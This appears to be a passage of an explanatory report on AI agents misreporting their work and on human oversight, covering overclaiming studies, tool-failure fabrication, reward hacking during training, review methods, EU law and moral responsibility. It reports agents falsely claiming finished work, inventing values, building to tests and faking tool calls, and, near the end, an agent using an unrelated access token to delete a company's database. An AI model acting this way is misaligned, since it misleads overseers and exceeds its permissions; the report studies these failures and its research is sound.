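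| Yang and colleagues | Reports | 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions | At least one unfaithful claim, however small | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Problems | 16,118 problems that developers raised | The agent misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Mittal and colleagues | Failures | 6,623 failures in Reddit posts | Any kind of misrepresentation | 17.3% |
| Study of severe overselling | Sessions | Coding sessions in general | Blatant or seriously harmful overselling | 1.8% |

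The 80.4% figure leaves out every agent that did the whole job, and it comes from tasks that tempt agents to stop early. The 22.58% figure covers only sessions in which someone complained, so it would rise if agents became much better at following instructions but reported their work as badly as before.

The 37.24% and 1.8% figures both describe ordinary sessions, and differ mainly in how bad a claim has to be to count. A report that gives 14 pending tasks when there were 10 counts towards the first figure but would be very unlikely to count towards the second. In a thousand sessions like these, several hundred reports might contain something wrong, with severe overselling in about 18 sessions. The first figure is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the details of a report, while the second is a better starting point for a company that runs thousands of sessions a week and wants to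 know how often a report might lead to disaster.

The studies of real coding also share data, so they confirm each other less than independent studies would. Yang and colleagues and the severe overselling study both drew on SWE-chat, which also supplied more than a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues examined. Claude models, mostly running in Claude Code, produced 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses for which the model is known. The results may therefore reflect one company's models and their early users more than agents in general. None of these studies measures how often agents misreport when they reconcile accounts or send emails.

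### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their own models

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. Some of these cards now cover false claims of completion. OverclaimBench notes that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models score such claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the kinds of misbehaviour seen in coding work.

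The most encouraging figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as reported by the technology blog Digital Applied (2026). In one evaluation, a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5.

That seems to conflict with OverclaimBench, in which Fable 5 misled in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. A difference between the tasks may explain this: a failed test leaves an error message that the model can see when it summarises the session, while a file the agent never opened leaves no message. The improvement in Anthropic's test may therefore be real but make little difference in the invoice example, where the log contains nothing about the 50 unopened invoices.

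*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of the same Anthropic card, describes six recurring kinds of failure from 886 sessions of everyday use inside the company, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model can pass on its subagents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", because it more often goes along with standing instructions to assert things it knows to be false. This matters to deployers, who may not know what instructions the system provider has written.

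OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal Codex tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many alarms for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The alarms cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so false reports may have fallen by more than half, by less, or not at all. OpenAI also cautions that its tests have limits when a model can tell it is being tested. A model that behaves better when observed could score well and still misreport its work in ordinary use.

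### When a failed tool looks like a working one

Some misreporting begins when a tool does not deliver what the agent needs. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, set up a situation in which a model could not possibly get the right answer. It had to look up a value in a fictional company system, such as the balance of an account, and the tool always returned something unusable. The honest response was to say so. A model could instead invent a balance, pass on a garbled value as if it were real, or blame a rule that did not exist ("I am not able to access account balances"). Sethi and colleagues count all of these as dishonest, whatever the model may have intended:

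dishonest rate = (made-up or garbled values given as answers + false excuses) ÷ all failed lookups

With typical instructions for a working product, the rate was 14.10% across 688 lookups. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's output showed that it had failed.

| What the tool returned | Status it gave | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% |
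| Reply cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| Empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| Reply without the needed field | OK | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Garbled value | OK | 23.3% |
| The word "REDACTED" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |

The model did worst when something other than an answer appeared where the answer should have been. The broken planning tool was a real example, because it returned a message saying the user had answered but did not include the answer.

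Sethi and colleagues then added a short paragraph of instructions that told the model to write a line before answering, giving the lookup's status as OK or FAILED, and listed what counted as a failure. The dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, or from 97 responses to six. Two versions of an instruction that only told the model to check the tool's reply helped less, leaving rates of 4.51% and 6.54%. The status line probably helped more because it gave the model something acceptable to write other than an answer. Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard instructions supplied with nine popular toolkits for building agents, and none explained what to do when a tool fails.

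These results come mostly from one small and fairly old model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three others (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) also made up values, but Sethi and colleagues did not test the status line on them. When they added the status line to the instructions from three of the toolkits, it helped less than in the main test. With one toolkit, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. Every lookup in the experiment failed, so it is also unknown how often the status line would make a model report failure when a tool had worked.

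Newer models can misreport even an obvious failure if the user pushes them. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models a request and a tool result that plainly showed a failure, such as a missing attachment, and collected 3,600 responses. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of the responses falsely claimed success. The rate was 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

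In the first three models tested, which included those two, almost all of the false claims came when the user either demanded a choice between fixed answers or asked the model to hide the failure. When the user demanded a fixed answer, the models falsely claimed success in 85.0% of responses. With neutral wording the rate was close to zero, which fits Sethi and colleagues' result for announced errors. The requests differed in content as well as wording, so the comparison does not prove that pressure alone made the difference. But a manager who writes "just confirm that everything is reconciled" may be asking for a false report without meaning to.

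Zhu and colleagues also found that the overall rate depended on how agents were asked to report. Telling them not to claim anything unsupported lowered it from 22.8% to 9.3%. Giving them a fixed form with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next step lowered it to 0.8% and raised the share of useful responses from 74.9% to 98.8%. The form changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show which of them helped. The tasks were short and artificial, and all of them involved a tool that had failed.

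In the invoice example, no tool failed. The agent opened 190 invoices and then stopped, so an instruction about failed lookups would not have applied. A form with the fields "invoices received" and "invoices opened" might have helped, especially if ordinary software filled in both numbers before the model wrote the rest.

An agent may also fail to notice that it cannot do the job. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could complete and removed a tool that every successful attempt had used. They asked nine models to judge whether each task was still possible and to stop if it was not. The rate at which models carried on anyway ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for a small version of Qwen3.5. Splitting the work between a planner and an agent that carried out the plan cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. Cheng and colleagues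 did not examine what the models reported afterwards, but an agent that has not recognised an obstacle can hardly mention it to the user.

### How training could teach agents to overclaim

When an agent skips half a folder but claims to have read it all, the usual explanation is that training rewarded reports like that. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued that agents pursue apparent success and oversell unfinished work. Greenblatt mostly gives agents very hard tasks whose results are hard to check, and acknowledges that this makes such behaviour more common and more visible than in typical use.

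Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. If the grader sees only the final report, or does not check it against the log, a convincing false claim can score as well as a true one.

A simplified example shows how strong the incentive to overclaim could be. Suppose a grader gives one point for a report of finished work, 0.3 points for an honest report of partial work, and nothing for a false claim that it catches. If it catches a share *p* of false claims, a false claim earns 1 − *p* points on average. Overclaiming therefore scores higher than honestly reporting partial work whenever the grader catches less than 70% of false claims. Finishing the work would earn the full point, but on a long and dull task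 it takes far more steps, and the model may not manage it.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes two ways training could lead agents to claim work they have not done. One is specification gaming, in which agents sometimes make such false claims during training and the grader does not detect them. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the training tasks are so easy that agents always do the work they report. Training then does not distinguish finishing a job from reporting that it is finished, and a model that had learned only to report would look honest until it met a job it did not finish. Better graders would help with the first problem, but with the second, even a perfect grader would find nothing to correct until training included jobs that tempt agents to stop early.

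Scoring a whole attempt with one number could add to misreporting. If an agent does good work on most of a task and exaggerates in the last paragraph of its report, a high score reinforces the exaggeration along with the work.

Some evidence supports this account. OpenAI blamed its earlier model o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Earlier experiments also found that training on human ratings can make a model better at convincing the raters without making it correspondingly more accurate. METR, an independent tester of AI models, reports that cheating is concentrated in its hardest tasks, where finishing takes the most work and claiming to have finished takes no more than usual. METR also investigated the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 while trying to game a test. Some of them expected the scorer to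 read their records and experimented with tampering, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

Agents also shape their work to fit a check when they can see one. In *Building to the Test* (2026), two coding agents had to rebuild a software component as a library that other programs could use, and the researchers scored the result with 222 automatic tests. When the agents could use the tests as they worked, they scored almost perfectly, but they put the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page and left the library unused or missing. Without access to the tests, they produced a real but unfinished library. The study had only 18 runs, and it does not show how training led to this behaviour.

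The link from training to false reports in today's agents is still a conjecture. OverclaimBench describes testing it as beyond the scope of the work. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that reads only the report and one with a grader that also checks the log, and compare how often each overclaims.

Some unfaithful claims may arise more simply, when a model fills in what it expects to read. The same researchers gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if it had recognised a familiar argument. It also claimed in these reports that it had checked the proof line by line and that every step was justified, though the faulty step had no justification. An agent could make the same mistake with an invoice that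 resembles many others, even if it opened every file.

### Training agents to admit unfinished work

If rewards can teach agents to overclaim, they might also teach them to admit what they have not done. OpenAI tested this by giving o3 impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure, and reported that this reduced the model's false claims.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* questions how far such a fix carries over. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This does not show that the training failed, because nobody has run the same test on a version of GPT-5.6 without it, which might have misled even more often. The tasks also differed, and a model can learn to admit that a job is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped halfway through a possible one. The paper also cites an experiment in which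 ordinary safety training removed bad behaviour from conversations but not from work with tools.

In late 2025, OpenAI described another approach, called confessions. After giving its main answer, the model writes a second account of whether it followed its instructions. The reward for this account depends only on its honesty, and admitting that the main answer overclaimed does not lower the main answer's reward. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking this way and found that it often confessed to faults its main answer had hidden, although training improved the honesty of the confessions only modestly.

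Confessions work only if telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward, and the evidence that it is is strongest when the misbehaviour is flagrant. An agent that has lost count of its invoices, or mistaken recognising a document for checking it, may confess to nothing because it has not noticed a fault. A confession also leaves the original report unchanged, so the office manager would still read "All 240 invoices checked and reconciled" and would have no warning unless the product also displayed the confession or held back the payments when there was one.

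## What counts as human review

Training has not made agents' reports reliable enough to trust on their own, so someone still has to check the work. Review means that a person examines an agent's action or result, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. Clicking "approve" or reading a summary may not amount to review, because recent experiments show that people who do so often miss serious mistakes.

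A person is reviewing an agent's work only if they have four things: information about what the agent did beyond its own description, enough time to examine that information, the competence to recognise a mistake in it, and the power to change the outcome by refusing, correcting or undoing the action. An accountant with the full log and plenty of time can investigate a payment made last month that can't be recovered, but this isn't review because the accountant can no longer change the outcome.

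Organisations can arrange review in several ways, which catch different problems:

| Form of review | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A harmful action, before it happens | Work the agent never did | Constant interruptions, and attention that fades |
| Inspection of the finished result | Mistakes that show in the result | Defects that look right, and harm already done | Time, which grows with the amount of work |
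| Random sampling | Problems common enough to turn up in the sample | Most individual mistakes | A careful check of each sampled item |
| Review of flagged exceptions | The problems that the flagging rule covers | Everything else | Building and testing the rule, and dealing with false alarms |

Having a person approve each action does nothing about skipped work, because an agent asks permission only for things it is about to do. The invoice agent would not have requested approval to leave 50 invoices unopened.

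### Approving each action

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers who saw the command early in the session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

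The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they might have taken more care with their own files than they did in a test environment. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing an automatic replacement for these requests. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that a long series of approvals means anyone looked closely.

Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to run commands. Some of the rejected plans probably reflect a change of mind or personal taste, but people may also think harder about plans, which are larger decisions and come up less often. Approving a plan is not a review of the work that follows, because the agent may depart from the plan.

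Many people turn off permission requests, and experienced users do so more often than new ones. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Watching the agent live is also difficult. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes people supervising an agent on a split screen, with its written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

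*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces research on this problem to psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, yet still has to step in when the machine fails. Later research found that people monitor reliable systems less closely and sometimes accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

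### Inspecting the finished work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Twelve of them worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent work and did most of their checking afterwards. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how the code worked.

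More often, the developers took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the summary and the code for anything odd. Some also trusted the agent when it used a tool or programming language they did not know, even though they were least able to spot mistakes there. Correcting the agent added to the work, because the agent might change other parts of the code at the same time, and the developer then had to read everything again.

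Interviews cannot show how many mistakes get past these shortcuts. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured this by planting defects in an agent's code. Each of 36 people used the agent for six short programming tasks. Two tasks had correct code, two had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a "silent" defect that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

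In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but often in ways that would not reveal the defect. In one task, which resembled the invoice example, the code had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Across all the tasks, there were 35 cases in which participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

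Programming skill and time spent both seemed to matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, though some of the extra time probably went on the repair.

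A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came right after a task with failed checks. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. Only six people were in that second group, so the drop is only suggestive.

People may intend to check more than they do. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 69% of the 16 spreadsheet users said they double-checked an AI's calculations by hand. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also checked but still missed most of the silent defects.

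### Whether a better display helps

If reviewers miss mistakes because the record is hard to read, a clearer display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that finds information and performs tasks on the web. The agent shows its user a trace, which is a list of its steps with screenshots. Unlike an execution log, a trace can include the agent's own descriptions of what it did. One participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket contained only two of them.

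The researchers then tried other ways to present the trace. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

In the last experiment, 12 new participants judged answers using both the ordinary trace and an improved display, which added the requirements and assumptions and linked each to its evidence. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new display, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. Participants correctly identified wrong answers faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with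 the ordinary trace.

The new display put a green tick beside each requirement recorded as met in the agent's trace, even if the trace was wrong. A display based on an agent's account makes that account easier to read but doesn't correct its errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence.

### Checking a random sample

Sampling saves effort by leaving most of the work unchecked. How large the sample has to be depends on how common the problem is. If a share *p* of sessions contain a severe misreport and a reviewer picks *n* sessions at random, then:

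chance of picking at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For this chance to reach 95%, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). At the 1.8% rate of severe overselling in everyday coding sessions, the reviewer has to check 165 sessions. At the 37% rate of reports with at least one unfaithful claim, seven reports are enough. A company whose agent writes one report a night could therefore find out within days that the agent gets details wrong, but would need about five and a half months of reports for a 95% chance of finding a severe case.

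The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every misreport in the sample. A reviewer who recognised only 40% of them would need to check 415 sessions. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed roughly that share of silent defects.

The reviewer also has to compare each report with the log. "All 240 invoices checked and reconciled" reads the same whether it is true or false, so someone could study 165 reports closely without the log and find no errors.

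Sampling can work within a single report too. Suppose the office manager picked 13 of the 240 invoices at random each morning and checked the log to see whether the agent had opened them. For the night in question, the sample would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of the 50 invoices the agent never opened. It would have had only about a 5% chance of including the duplicate, but finding any unopened invoice would have been a reason to look for others. The method works here because the agent skipped so many invoices. If it had skipped only the duplicate, the manager would almost certainly have missed it.

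### Reviewing only what software flags

Software can also check everything and involve a person only when it finds something suspicious. In Claude Code's auto mode, a program checks each action and blocks the risky ones, and the agent then tries a safer approach or asks the user. In Anthropic's experiment, the program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers refused only six that the program would have allowed.

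Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the people who chose auto mode may have had different habits or work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

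Requiring human approval only for commands that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a folder with everything in it, would interrupt people very little. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 such commands in 355,942 tool calls (0.3%), or about one for every five sessions. Someone asked to approve only those would have far more time for each.

But a rule covers only what its designer thought of. A rule about destructive commands would not have helped in the invoice example, because stopping early is not a command. A rule that held every payment above $10,000 until someone looked at it would have stopped the second $18,000 payment but let a duplicate $900 bill through.

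### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for problems, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

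*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

Together, the two articles cover information, competence and power fairly directly. Neither lists time as something an overseer needs, although an overseer with no time to look at the output arguably lacks the "necessary support".

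These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and in August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, attributes the heavier than expected burden on companies partly to delays in preparing the technical standards they need to comply.

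Much routine office and coding work will remain outside these duties even then. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas that the stand-alone category covers. Matching a company's invoices or repairing its website would not normally fall under any of them. The classification depends on how a company uses the system, so the invoice agent could become high-risk if the office manager also asked it to rank job applicants.

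Ordinary offices do have a lighter duty. Organisations that provide or deploy any AI system must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the amendment, they had to ensure that staff understood it well enough.

### How much review routine work needs

For most routine work, the AI Act leaves deployers to decide how much to review. The practical case for light review is that delegation is pointless if checking takes as long as doing the job. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI and found that they checked less when little was at stake, they were in a hurry, or the AI had done well before. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody could follow everything an agent does. Adding more approvals could even make things worse if each harmless request leaves people less alert to a dangerous one.

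Mitchell and colleagues argue that there is a deeper problem than lack of time. People who stop doing a job gradually lose the skill to judge it, so someone who relies on an agent for years may become a worse reviewer. They also warn that careless approvals could feed back into training and reinforce poor oversight. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from studies of chatbots, so it is uncertain how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills. They propose supporting reviewers better, for example by rotating the job, training people to notice when they are tired, and building in pauses at important moments.

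Routine work is not always low-risk. Matching invoices is repetitive, but one missed duplicate cost one company $18,000. A nominal reviewer may also take the blame for mistakes they had no real chance to catch.

The experiments suggest that reviewers are more useful when they make a few decisions with good evidence and enough time, and neither side gives much reason to have a person approve everything. Light review seems reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo and someone regularly compares a sample of reports with the log. Light review is much harder to defend for payments and promises to outsiders, which the company may be unable to take back.

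### Whether the office manager reviewed the invoices

The office manager in the invoice example read one line, which the agent had written. That line gave no independent information about the work. The log did, but the manager never looked at it.

The manager was also short of time. Checking all 240 invoices at two minutes each would have taken eight hours, on top of the manager's other duties. The manager could probably have recognised a duplicate bill with both copies on the desk, but might not have known how to read an execution log.

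The manager had limited power to change the outcome, and less as time passed. The $18,000 left the account overnight, before the manager saw the report. The next morning, the company might still have recovered the money by asking the supplier, but after the bankruptcy it could not. The agent had also sent the email about the $900 fee already.

The manager therefore received a report but did not review the work, and could hardly have done so under this arrangement. The company could have held the payments until morning and used the log to give the manager a list of the invoices the agent had not opened. There were 50, including the duplicate, and checking them would have taken less than two hours.

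## Whether anyone is morally responsible for what an unsupervised agent does

The office manager had no real chance to catch the unopened invoices, so it seems unfair to blame the manager for the lost $18,000, and perhaps nobody deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people who make or use learning machines often have too little control over what the machines do to be responsible for it. Philosophers have debated ever since whether this gap is real, and *The Start Button Problem* (2025) observes that no proposed solution has won general agreement.

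### The argument for a gap

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. No human has enough knowledge of, or control over, a particular act of a learning machine.
3. The machine cannot be morally responsible either.
4. So nobody is morally responsible for that act.

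Matthias illustrates the first premise with a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and a sandstorm hides the ground. If the vehicle fell into a hole, nobody would blame the technician. Society would treat the loss as an accident and spread the cost, for example through taxes or insurance.

The second premise depends on how learning machines differ from ordinary ones. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine behaves differently. But no manual can list everything a learning machine will do. In one of Matthias's examples, an executive misses an important meeting after waiting half an hour for a lift that adapts to the building's traffic. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because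 the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

Engineers cannot read what a neural network has learned the way they could read a list of rules. They can only test it and draw conclusions from its behaviour. Close supervision is often impossible because the machine works too fast or has information its operator lacks.

A language model's training usually ends before a customer uses it, so the point about machines that keep changing themselves applies less to AI agents than to the lift. The other points still apply. In the invoice example, nobody at the company could have predicted that the agent would stop after 190 invoices on that particular night.

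Matthias wrote about human responsibility and left the third premise unstated. Vallor and Vierkant (2024) defend it in *Find the Gap*. A morally responsible agent must at least be able to understand moral considerations, reflect on them and be moved by them, and they argue that no machine today can.

### Blame for the decision to delegate

Even if nobody could foresee the act, someone chose to use a machine they knew to be unpredictable. A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink and drive. People also hold owners responsible for dogs that bite without warning. If responsibility can be traced back to an earlier choice, the second premise may be true without excusing anyone.

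Defenders of the responsibility gap reply that delegating is often the right decision, because refusing to use machines as they become safer and more useful would also do harm. A sensible decision does not become blameworthy just because it turns out badly. Matthias adds that a statistic about how well lifts run in general doesn't guarantee that any particular lift will run well.

This reply protects careful people much better than careless ones. Someone who knows that an agent misreports a certain share of its work cannot predict the next false report, but can decide how much checking the job needs. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might deserve blame for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning. The disagreement is therefore mainly about cases in which everyone took reasonable care. In those cases nobody may deserve blame, but that was already true of the technician and the Mars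 vehicle. (Courts ask a related question about foreseeable harm when they decide who must pay.)

A further objection is that the argument sets its standard of control too high. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) attributes the gap to users, developers and deployers all lacking complete control over an agent. But nobody has complete control over an employee, or even over their own attention. Vallor and Vierkant cite psychological research suggesting that hunger, tiredness and unnoticed biases affect people's decisions, although researchers dispute some of these findings. A patient can hold a doctor responsible for a missed diagnosis even if the doctor never finds out why they missed it. Partial control seems to be enough for some responsibility, and the people who choose an agent's permissions and checks have at least partial control.

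### When many people each had a small part

If no individual can answer for what an agent did, perhaps an organisation can. Companies already apologise, pay compensation and change their procedures after failures that no single employee caused. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed AI responsibility gap is one of two older problems: how to divide responsibility among many people, or whether a group itself can be responsible.

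Responsibility is hard to divide when many people contribute to an outcome, which is known as the problem of many hands. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts a 1996 example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly entered a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician delivered another. Many programmers and executives had a part in the machine, so it was hard to say which of them was responsible.

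Holding an organisation responsible does not always solve this problem. Vallor and Vierkant imagine a driverless vehicle that ploughs through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam. They argue that a corporate fine would not satisfy the victims or restore trust. Yet punishing one engineer for a tiny contribution would seem unjust, and holding society as a whole responsible would give no particular person a duty to act.

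But a small contribution to the harm can still be a serious fault. An engineer who ignores a known defect has done something wrong even if ten colleagues could also have caught it. Often the difficulty is finding evidence of who knew what. After a loss like a double payment, the injured party may also be satisfied with an explanation and a refund from the company, and not care which employee was to blame.

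### Blaming the nearest person

People who want to hold someone responsible can also make the opposite mistake of blaming a human operator who had little power to prevent the failure. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and the reactor's core partly melted. News reports blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that others had designed the control room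 and that managers had skimped on maintenance.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while the software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down.

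A responsibility gap occurs when people who contributed to a harm escape blame because each had too little control. In a moral crumple zone, one person takes the blame despite also having had too little control. Trying to avoid the gap can create a crumple zone, for example when a company names an employee as the "human in the loop" but gives them no time to check anything. The Therac-25 technicians were not blamed in this way, partly because they had no way of knowing about the malfunction and partly because investigators had already blamed the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

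### Whether accountability needs mutual vulnerability

Vallor and Vierkant think arguments about knowledge and control miss the main problem. In their view, people hold each other responsible partly to help each other become more responsible. Anger or a demand for an explanation can lead someone to take more care, but only if that person can feel guilty, lose others' respect or suffer in some other way. The person acting and the person who may be harmed are vulnerable to each other, because one can cause harm and the other can react to it.

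Vallor and Vierkant compare two wrong diagnoses that leave a patient disabled. In the first, the patient sees a doctor, whose reputation, income and self-confidence are at stake. In the second, the patient uploads test results to an automatic system, and a medical professional occasionally checks a sample of its diagnoses. The doctor may be no better able than the professional to explain the mistake, but has to face the patient, whom the professional may never know exists. The machine cannot feel anything about the mistake, and the people behind it are too far away to be affected. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap.

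They also argue that people can owe an answer without deserving blame. Suppose you borrow a friend's car, park it safely, and see a passing driver scrape it. You did nothing wrong, but you still owe your friend an explanation and perhaps help with the police report.

Mutual vulnerability is a better explanation of why blame works than of who deserves it, since a fraudster who feels no shame and lives safely abroad is still to blame. But the idea is useful for judging an accountability arrangement, because a person named as responsible has little reason to take care if they lose nothing when things go wrong and never hear from anyone harmed.

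### A coding agent deletes a company's database

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token, which works like a password, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

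The deletion took nine seconds and also made the backups unavailable. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says PocketOS created it only to manage web addresses, and that every such token had full power over the account. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says more limited tokens existed, but admits that Railway did not make it obvious which one to choose.

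| Party | What it chose | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | To run an agent where it could find the token, and to rely on Railway's backups | Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups |
| Railway | To let one command delete a volume immediately, without confirmation | People delete things by mistake; its own dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action |
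| Cursor | To advertise protections against destructive actions | The protections could fail; Crane says a Cursor employee had acknowledged a critical bug in one of them in December 2025 |

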